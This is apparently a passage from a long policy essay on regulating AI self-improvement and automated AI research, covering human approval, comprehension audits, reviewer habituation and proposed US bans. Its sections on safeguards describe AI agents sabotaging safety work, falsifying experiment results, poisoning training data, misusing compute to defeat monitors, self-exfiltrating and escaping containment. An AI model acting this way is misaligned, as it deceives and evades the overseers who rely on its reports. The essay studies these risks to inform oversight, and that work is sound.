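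The capability rule has its oddest result in the fourth row. A model that writes training code under close supervision may be able to continue without it, and if so, the rule forbids the model however careful its developer is. The act rule permits almost everything if the developer is allowed to ask for one large approval instead of many small ones. The process rule is the only one that clearly forbids A-Evolve-Training, but if memory counts as improvement, it also forbids a model that remembers what its user told it last week.

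### Too broad or too narrow

If a law forbade AI systems from playing any part in lasting improvements to themselves or other AI systems, every frontier developer would be in breach the same day. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists training on self-generated data and adapting harnesses during deployment among the ways AI systems already take part in their own improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) already described self-improving software as common. One of its examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, that optimizes its own code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London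 noted that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have worked by self-improvement for decades. A regulator with a rule this broad would have to overlook most breaches, and nobody could predict which ones it would pursue.

A limit could instead forbid only full recursive self-improvement, meaning no human involvement at all, but then one human step anywhere would take the work outside the rule. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* quotes a conversation in which the AI researcher Yi Tay describes such a step. When a training job fails, he pastes the bug into a coding tool, lets the tool fix it and relaunches the job. "I almost don't look at the bug", he said. Because a person takes part every time, a rule that requires only some human involvement would allow this, and it would not address whether this kind of approval should count.

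The word "itself" leaves another loophole. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes three routes to recursive improvement: changes to code and system designs, better data, and many agents dividing the work. A developer could have one model write data for a second, which then tunes a third. The developer would end up with a better model, though no system would have improved itself. The Beijing statement's sentence about creating new systems closes most of this loophole, provided that "creating" includes doing only part of the work.

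A more promising approach is to forbid particular kinds of change. Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish four. A task-local change corrects only the current answer. A persistent change alters something the system keeps, such as its weights, memory or tools. A structural change alters the "improver", the procedure that proposes further changes. A criterion change alters the evaluator or the definition of success. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) draws much the same distinction for robots, between running an existing training procedure, which is ordinary improvement, and changing that procedure's objective or selection criterion and keeping the change for later rounds.

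A rule could let systems make persistent changes on their own but require human approval for structural and criterion changes. It would not restrict distillation or AI feedback. It would apply to A-Evolve-Training at the point where the meta agent rewrote the search policy, which is roughly where an outsider might want human review. It also fits the fear behind these proposals, since people lose much of their control once a system sets the test of its own progress. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that a loop with a fixed improver can still produce gains that accumulate over many rounds, so a developer could get a far more capable model without triggering the rule.

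### The five-level scale

"The Last AI Built by Humans", a September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, divides progress toward recursive self-improvement into five levels. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. As CNA describes the scale, an AI system at Level 1 only carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels it decides what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after deployment. At Level 5 it persistently refines the methods that improve AI. Correcting a single answer does not count, because gains must last beyond one task and pass to successor systems.

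The paper presents the scale as a road map and predicts that the ability to automate AI research will become a competitive advantage. The scale can still help to place a limit. A line just above Level 1 would let models write data and score answers within procedures that people designed, but not choose the procedure. That would forbid A-Evolve-Training, whose agents chose their own changes to the recipe and data, and probably much ordinary work with research agents. A line just below Level 5 would allow all of this and forbid only systems that keep improving the methods of improvement. This is closer to what worries people, but the limit would come late, when the system was already choosing its own upgrades and deciding what it needed to learn.

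Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so "there may never be an obvious 'last' model built by humans". This is a difficulty for any line on the scale, but laws often draw sharp lines on gradual scales, and a somewhat arbitrary line can still be useful.

More seriously, the levels measure what the system decides but omit how capable it is and whether people take part, and a limit needs to account for both. A-Evolve-Training revised its own search policy, which looks like a small piece of Level 5, but it produced a model that is good at logic puzzles. A frontier model at Level 2 could be far more dangerous. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a rival scale, from L0 to L3, that rises from adaptation within one task to proof that a revised improver improves things faster, and it records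 human involvement separately. Separate recording is better for a law because people might approve every change a Level 5 system proposes or leave a Level 1 procedure unwatched for a month.

### Does a concrete line drift from the risk?

Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers whether they wanted a red line on automating AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would make every other AI risk worse.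 In 17 interviews, researchers feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

The figure of 20 in 25 is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part. Some were invited because they had published on recursive self-improvement, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. A single author devised the categories for analysing the interviews, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before Claude Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, either of which might have changed some participants' minds.

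The researchers were split on red lines. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" if someone crosses it. That is closer to a trigger for action than to a ban, and some participants might have liked an outright ban even less.

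Several of the doubts concerned timing. One researcher at a frontier company thought that developers might reach a threshold and find that it was "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have needlessly blocked useful progress. A former frontier company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This counts somewhat in their favour, because outsiders can at least understand a crude rule.

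A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit raised the deeper objection that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it should prevent, meaning a runaway form of recursive self-improvement. Nobody can measure "autonomous self-improvement" directly, so a regulator has to pick something measurable, perhaps a score on a test of AI research skills. A model that is excellent at carrying out experiments but poor at choosing them, which is roughly how Anthropic describes Claude, might then cross the line. Another model might score just below the line and still do dangerous work in practice. Developers would also have a reason to train their models to score below it.

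This is a good argument against capability rules, but a much weaker one against a rule about people's part in the work. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for their participants as a process that, past a certain point, "no longer requires human intervention". Requiring people to intervene at stated points therefore addresses a feature of the danger itself, while a benchmark score measures something that might or might not accompany it. An inspector can ask who approved a training run and what they had read, and those questions will still make sense when today's benchmarks are out of date.

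Regulators will probably also want capability tests to decide which developers need watching, and these can be better than a single score. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a "swap test", in which an older and a newer improver start from the same system with the same budget, and an independent audit compares what each produces. This comes close to measuring whether systems are getting better at making better systems, which is what people fear. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four compared the old and new procedures from identical starting points on equal budgets. A regulator could require the test of the few companies that matter. It could also copy the most useful feature of A-Evolve-Training, an outside measure that overrides the internal one when the two disagree, and revise the red line each time they do.

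The reply does not fully remove the drift, because a process rule can also stop tracking the risk if the people in the loop no longer understand what they approve. A process rule also does not limit speed. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic happened while people were still setting the goals and approving the work.

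## What counts as human approval

The Beijing statement called for "explicit human approval" but did not define it, so a developer could satisfy it with a signature. A year later, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) noted that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear".

Human approval counts only if the approver knows what the developer is about to train and why. That includes the data, methods and computing power, and what the new model should do that the old one could not. The approver also has to understand safety details such as how staff will test the model and which results should stop the work. They need enough time to read the proposal and question the people behind it. They must be able to refuse, and the work must stop if they do. They should also be named as accountable for the result.

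There is some evidence that this last condition changes behaviour. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and were less biased towards accepting it.

An article in the National Law Review points out that financial regulation already requires broker-dealers to name the people who supervise their automated systems, and that a firm cannot escape liability for a faulty trading algorithm by blaming the software. The article suggests that AI developers document human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. Each highly autonomous system would have a senior person who answers for it, has the authority to pause it, and understands it well enough to know when to do so.

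The analogy helps with authority and responsibility but less with understanding. Regulators can examine a nuclear operator because the theory of reactors is well established, but nobody has a comparable theory of why a frontier model behaves as it does. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that it is vague about how much those people must understand.

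### Approval without assistance

The Beijing statement also called for human "assistance", and a developer can have human approval with little human assistance. Anthropic's index of automated research uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026, and none of the work measured was at AL5.

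The definition of AL4 includes a person who approves the outputs, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require that person to understand them. A rule that required only approval would let a developer move all of its research to AL4.

Assistance matters mostly because people learn about work by doing it. A researcher who chose the experiments and dealt with the failures knows things that a reader of the final report does not. But people may learn less when they work with AI. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. A legal duty to assist would therefore not guarantee understanding.

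### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues wrote their April 2025 paper after a two-day workshop of 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and policy. They asked what could go wrong once AI agents did most of the research and what developers should have in place by then, but they did not define approval.

Automation itself creates some of the risks. Agents with goals of their own could sabotage safety work, for example by planting dangerous knowledge in artificial training data or falsifying the results of safety experiments. A model used to judge other models could fail to report harmful behaviour. Agents could also use the company's computers for unauthorised work, such as research on defeating the systems that monitor them. A rogue employee might direct agents to do any of this. Sabotage would undermine approval directly, because the person deciding would be relying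 on false evidence.

The other risks come from speed. Agents might improve their own algorithms or write better training data for themselves, and so reach dangerous capabilities before governments noticed or developers had safeguards ready. Thieves might steal such a system, or it might copy itself out of the company, and it could then keep improving. Clymer and colleagues call these routes to rapid improvement speculative and say they are highly uncertain about them.

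They set two thresholds, with two safeguards due by each. A developer reaches the first threshold when giving up its AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then:

- Staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its systems and how it assures their safety.
- The company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

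The second threshold is harder to reach, and developers may never cross it. Agents would have to be able to attain catastrophic capabilities quickly, perhaps within a year, with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. They would also have to do it with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By then:

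- The company should rapidly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally.
- Its security should be good enough to stop outsiders, staff and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

Anthropic may already have crossed the first threshold, the break-even point, which is roughly where agents double what each researcher produces. In March 2026 its research staff estimated a fourfold gain, which would exceed that threshold even if the estimate is much too high. Clymer and colleagues intended the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing one doesn't oblige anyone to act. They also estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that started when the paper came out would still not be ready in December 2026.

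Under the first safeguard, which is the most relevant to approval, staff must understand the facts as well as have access to them. They should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring training data and experimental code, but they offer no test of whether staff understand what they see.

### Comprehension audits

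Bodkin and colleagues propose a test called a comprehension audit, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The audit covers a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a change to the training recipe or a new dataset. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

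The auditors first study the code, the results and the decision records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, limited to perhaps ninety minutes. They ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and what the team did about unexpected results. The contributors may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to answer for them. They must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the audit concerns what they understood at the time.

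The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings. Its members do not have to explain why the model behaves as it does any better than the rest of the field can. To pass, the team needs at least one person who can adequately answer each important question.

A smaller gap leads to a conditional pass with a deadline for correcting it. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has filled the gap. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to roll back affected releases. A team may appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline for a failed audit, which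 should reduce the temptation to bluff.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share *p* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits, and 17 would find nothing about four times in ten. Random audits could therefore expose a company that had broadly lost track of its research, but they would probably miss a single badly understood change. To find one, auditors would have to look for warning signs, such as code that nobody had commented on.

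Some evidence suggests that people are losing track, but it is inconclusive. Bodkin and colleagues studied merged code changes in open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others. The growth in code could explain much of this fall, because the same number of comments spread over almost three times as much code would give about 35% of the earlier rate. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use. Reviewers may therefore be paying as much attention in total as before, but spreading it over far more code.

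Comments are only a rough measure of understanding. Practices inside frontier companies may differ, but the few statements from people there are not reassuring. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Nobody has tried the audits at a frontier company, so there is no evidence yet that they would work. A pilot of 22 audits would take about three months, 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, which is a small commitment for such a company. The results might be hard to interpret, though. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone passed, it could mean that the staff understood their work or that the test was too easy. They also accept that auditors who depend on a company for money or access might go easy on it.

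The audits examine the people who did the research, but someone else may approve the next training run, relying on the team's understanding instead of their own. That is normal in any large organisation and probably unavoidable here. The exemption for model behaviour is a bigger gap, since a fault passed from one model to the next might show up only in its behaviour. Nobody could pass the audits without the exemption, so approval has to rest on both audits and tests of the model.

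### How much one approval should cover

Even a well-informed approver can do little if each approval covers too small or too large a piece of work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If each agent proposed one consequential change a day and a person needed 15 minutes to review it, review would take 7,500 hours a day, or about 940 people working eight hours each. Because agents also work at weekends, the company would need about 1,300 reviewers working five-day weeks.

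The figure of 940 assumes one change a day, and one a week would cut it to about 134. But one a day seems a reasonable assumption. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly a thousand per agent per day.

A rich company could pay 940 reviewers, but it would have more trouble finding that many people able to judge frontier research. Each reviewer would make 32 decisions a day with little idea of how the changes fitted together. In a study quoted by jc-aiwiki, Anthropic argued that making people approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but these reviewer figures support its argument.

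Anthropic's current practice is closer to supervision by exception. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Reviewing those 50 would take 12.5 hours a week at 15 minutes each. This process may catch misbehaving agents, but nobody is approving the research.

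At the other extreme, a rule could require approval only for large training runs. A developer starts perhaps a handful of these a year, so an approver could spend weeks on each. But every run would use code, data and methods that agents had spent months developing, and the approver would have read none of that work.

Several units of approval lie in between. One is the research direction, such as a new method for generating training data. A person can understand a proposal of this size and refuse it before the company has spent much. Approving directions also involves people in choosing goals, where they still add the most. However, the approver decides before there are any results, and agents may go on to do work the proposal did not mention.

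A compute budget is easier to check, because a company can measure how much compute its agents use. It limits how far the agents can go between human decisions. But the approver cannot tell from the budget what the agents are doing, and an experiment that uses little compute might produce an important new method.

Approval could also be required once per model generation, before each new model starts work on its successor. The approver could then examine a finished model and its test results, and would decide at the point where the cycle of self-improvement repeats. But the model would already exist, and the approver could learn little from its test results about the research it would go on to do.

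A combination would probably work better than any one of these. A developer could seek approval for each research direction along with a compute budget, return for a new decision when the budget ran out, and get separate approval before adding a new model to the work. Any change to the tests agents use to judge their own success would also need approval, however little compute it used. This might mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a year, depending on how broadly the developer defined its research directions, and a small group could study that many properly. Between decisions, the agents would still produce a great deal that nobody read, so the arrangement would depend on good monitoring.

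### How well people check automated work

Fewer decisions will not help if approvers stop looking closely at them. The nearest evidence comes from code review, where a person reads a proposed change and approves it, comments on it or requests changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on open-source projects during seven months of 2025. Pooled across reviewers, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell by half, and comments per review fell by 22%. The typical delay before a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests backlogs were growing.

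Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, so the work had not obviously become easier.

But the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues treat the drop in comments as a sign of less effort, but reviewers also comment less when they find fewer problems. Their data can't separate the two explanations. About half of the reviewers also did not become more approving.

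Developers' accounts make habituation more plausible. One developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes reviewers who "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". Others say that AI-written code takes longer to review properly because no human author can explain its purpose, so the reviewer has to work it out from the code. These opinions don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest why polished work might get less scrutiny than it needs.

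An approver who refuses every proposal exercises as little judgement as one who signs them all. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people who rely on AI too little reject useful work despite sufficient evidence.

People who approve research directions or training runs will mostly read summaries, and AI will write many of them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a review system in which agents write the descriptions of code changes, and it acknowledges that people may accept a detailed, authoritative description without checking it. An early mistake could then mislead every later stage. This is a prediction about a proposed system, but the concern is greater for training runs, because the approver is even less able to check a summary against the original work.

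### What AI reviewers can add

AI could do the reading that people have no time for, and AI reviewers are improving quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source code, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. The best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs when only its five most important comments on each change were counted. A model from five months earlier identified 47.7%. The newer reviewer also found 64.2% of the bugs that the original human reviewers had missed and people discovered only after the code was merged.

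Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The reviewers also did worse on large changes, and some were misled by descriptions of what the code did. Frontier training code is private, complex and full of local context, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how reviewers would perform on it. The Claude reviewer's catch rate of about a third in Anthropic's own test is consistent with this. All of these tests concern accidental bugs, so they don't show whether a model would catch sabotage by another model, especially one with the same weaknesses.

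AI help does not necessarily improve people's decisions. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

AI reviewers can still narrow the human task, because staff who cannot read all the code can instead study how reliable the reviewer is. Bodkin and colleagues discuss one way to do this, oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research process and sees whether the usual checks catch the attempt. A good record in such trials would give an approver some reason to trust the reviewer, but only against the kinds of sabotage the testers tried.

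## Outright prohibitions and the argument for them

Several American politicians and one of the best-known AI scientists want to ban fully automated training of successor AI systems, rather than allow it with human approval. Some of their proposed bans would last until the government has safety rules and an agency to enforce them, while others have no end date. Much of the argument for a ban rests on what people don't know yet, which is a better reason for a temporary ban than for a permanent one.

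### Bans that last until safeguards exist

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, has proposed the bill that deals most directly with recursive self-improvement. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, according to Stan (2026) in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, so it would eventually become a licensing system.

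Under Stan's proposal, employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Stan mentions no separate penalty for letting a model improve itself.

Khanna summarized the bill for CNBC in late September 2026, before he had introduced it, and Stan had not seen the text, so it is unclear how the bill defines self-improvement. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that on television that week, Khanna described self-improvement as "AI that can train itself" without people and said that nobody can build it yet. Under that definition, the ban would forbid nothing that companies do today, but the bill's wording may be looser.

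Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. Both bills went to committee. The House version would pause work on any model trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a model, or deploy one that was not already released. The rule would apply to work by both people and AI systems. But developers could presumably still let agents experiment on models below the threshold, and apply what the agents discovered to larger models once the pause ended.

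The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. A president who disliked the department and left its posts empty would therefore prolong the pause, even if the rules were ready.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the nonprofits that Khanna consulted, drafted an international agreement in 2025 that would also be temporary. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence until development could continue without catastrophic risk. Members would track AI chips to check on one another. The research ban would apply to human scientists even when they work without help from AI.

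### Permanent bans

The other part of the Sanders and Casar bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines this as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. The Standard's account of the introduced bill gives a higher threshold, AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. The summary's wording would also forbid a system that only matched people at most things, which several developers are openly trying to build.

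These definitions do not depend on how a developer made the system. A further clause in the bill affects automated research by restricting systems that could help create superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify the system's own functions.

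This is a very broad capability rule. A coding agent that can rewrite its own tools can arguably modify its own functions, and many current models can mislead people. Read literally, the clause might forbid models that companies already sell. The new department could perhaps narrow the clause, but then officials would decide what it prohibited.

The Standard reports that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors' summary also lists a "corporate death penalty" and compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Recklessness is a lower standard than intent, so a researcher might go to prison for ignoring the risk that a model could help to build superintelligence, which is harsh given how vaguely such a model is defined.

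People who worry about superintelligence disagree about the bill. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Speaking for himself, he called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

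Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan in 2026, included a ban on recursive self-improvement in his platform, "AI Under Control". He also proposed creating an agency that could inspect developers, block releases and order shutdowns, and pausing advanced development until that agency exists. Coverage in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, does not include an end date or a penalty for the ban on self-improvement, or details of how much help from AI it would allow.

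In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio made a narrower call, for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, BOL News reports. He argued that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if this could put them beyond meaningful human oversight. By the developers' own account, this ban would not yet stop any of their work. That month Bengio also told AFP that AI needs treaties and institutions, much as nuclear weapons do (The Straits Times, *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*).

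ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, suggested a fixed term instead. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would forbid superintelligence for 20 years and would also prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems. A fixed term avoids arguments about whether the safeguards are ready. But nobody knows how long the safety work will take, so the ban might end too early or continue long after it stopped being useful.

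The table compares the American proposals and Bengio's call.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Duration | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna, Human Control Over AI Act | Models that recursively improve themselves or change their own objectives or controls | Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system | Announced in September 2026, without a public text |
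| Sanders and Casar, pause | Training or changing models above 10^25 operations, or deploying unreleased ones | Until a new department has its staff and rules | Up to 20 years in prison for some reckless breaches; industry bans | In committee |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | Superintelligence, and some systems that could help to create it | Permanent | As for the pause | In committee |
| El-Sayed, "AI Under Control" | Recursive self-improvement | No end date given | None given | Campaign platform |
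| Bengio | Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement | No end date given | None given | Public appeal |

### What the 2026 elections changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs unless Congress passes it before the new members meet in January 2027.

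Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda on "day 1", The Standard reports. The party's leaders have not promised to do this. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get them. If every Democrat voted for it, it would need only four Republicans. President Donald Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI, is a much bigger obstacle. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republican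 senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many votes at today's level of concern. He guesses it would take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. He cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. The polling shows strong support for safety rules, but it doesn't show that voters want a ban or long prison terms for researchers.

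Trump's term runs until January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. If the developers meet their schedules and Trump does not change his position, an American ban might come too late to stop them from automating AI research.

Bills that stop short of a ban have better prospects. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, Lau and colleagues report. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would have the government track such work, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Both bills could provide reliable information about how far the automation has gone, which a later ban would need.

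### Whether full automation is likely soon

The argument for a ban begins with the claim, which many developers believe, that they may soon be able to automate all of their research. Anthropic says Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, dismisses anyone with a firm timetable as "deluded or selling something". But he adds that some of the most aggressive predictions made 10 or 15 years ago about AI's capabilities have come true.

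Other experts don't find the process credible. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, responded to Anthropic's June essay in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He thought AI writing more code showed that the technology was helpful but not "a great leap". Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". Anthropic's plan to go public gives some reason for suspicion.

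Peter Bentley's point that programs have improved themselves for decades also raises a doubt about the argument for prohibition, because none of those programs has escaped its makers' control. They tend to stop improving, as the self-improving compiler does. Zittrain describes a similar view that language models mainly match patterns in what people have already done and cannot make the conceptual leaps that improvement requires.

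Those older programs searched among options people had given them, whereas a model such as Claude can work on the training code and suggest new experiments. Zittrain notes that some people think today's systems can draw on enough human ideas to build and test designs quite unlike their own. METR's October assessment, which came after Giansiracusa's comments, is also better evidence than a count of lines of code. But METR found that AI was mainly speeding up human researchers, so the sceptics may still be right that AI cannot run the whole process.

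A ban on full recursive self-improvement can be justified before anyone is certain that it is possible. If it is impossible, the ban sacrifices almost nothing, provided that it covers nothing else. A broader ban needs a stronger case, because it would sacrifice a lot even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the Sanders and Casar bill "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This is a serious objection to the 10^25 pause, but a weaker one to a ban on full automation alone, since people and AI could still build a better medical model together. However, if full automation would make research much faster, even a narrow ban would delay a great deal of useful work.

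### Whether people would lose control for good

Supporters of prohibition also argue that full automation could permanently take control away from people. Zittrain compares the process to a family in which each AI creates a better child, which then creates its own. Each generation's tasks might include refining the definition of "better". After several generations, the systems might pursue a goal that nobody chose, and people would no longer understand the work well enough to correct it.

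Rapid self-improvement would make this harder to notice in time. The Common Dreams opinion piece *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos* cites former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and other experts, who think self-improvement could take AI from human level to vastly superhuman within a few months. It also warns that AI might invent entirely new kinds of AI, for which today's guardrails and safety tests would be useless.

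Permanence is important to the argument because harm that can't be undone is a reason to forbid something in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. After an ordinary accident, companies can pay compensation and regulators can learn from what happened, but neither would be possible if people permanently lost control of AI systems.

Zittrain himself says that such a process is hard to start, because each generation has to judge what counts as better. If one did start, people would still own the data centres and could cut the power. That would work only if someone noticed the problem and was willing to act before the system had copied itself elsewhere, and a company whose research depended on its agents would have a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

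In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) calls the recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. The incidents show that agents can escape an environment meant to contain them, but the attack on Hugging Face did not cause a permanent loss of control. They make loss of control plausible, but the evidence that any loss would be irreversible is still mostly theoretical.

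Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, worries more about who controls AI. In posts that Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes on his blog, Howard argues that recursive self-improvement should be open to as many people as possible, to avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency for warning about self-improvement while using its best model for frontier research.

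His proposal would help reduce the concentration of power but would increase the number of groups that could lose control of a system. His charge of inconsistency is fair, and it also supports a law that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else.

### Whether anyone can show that it is safe

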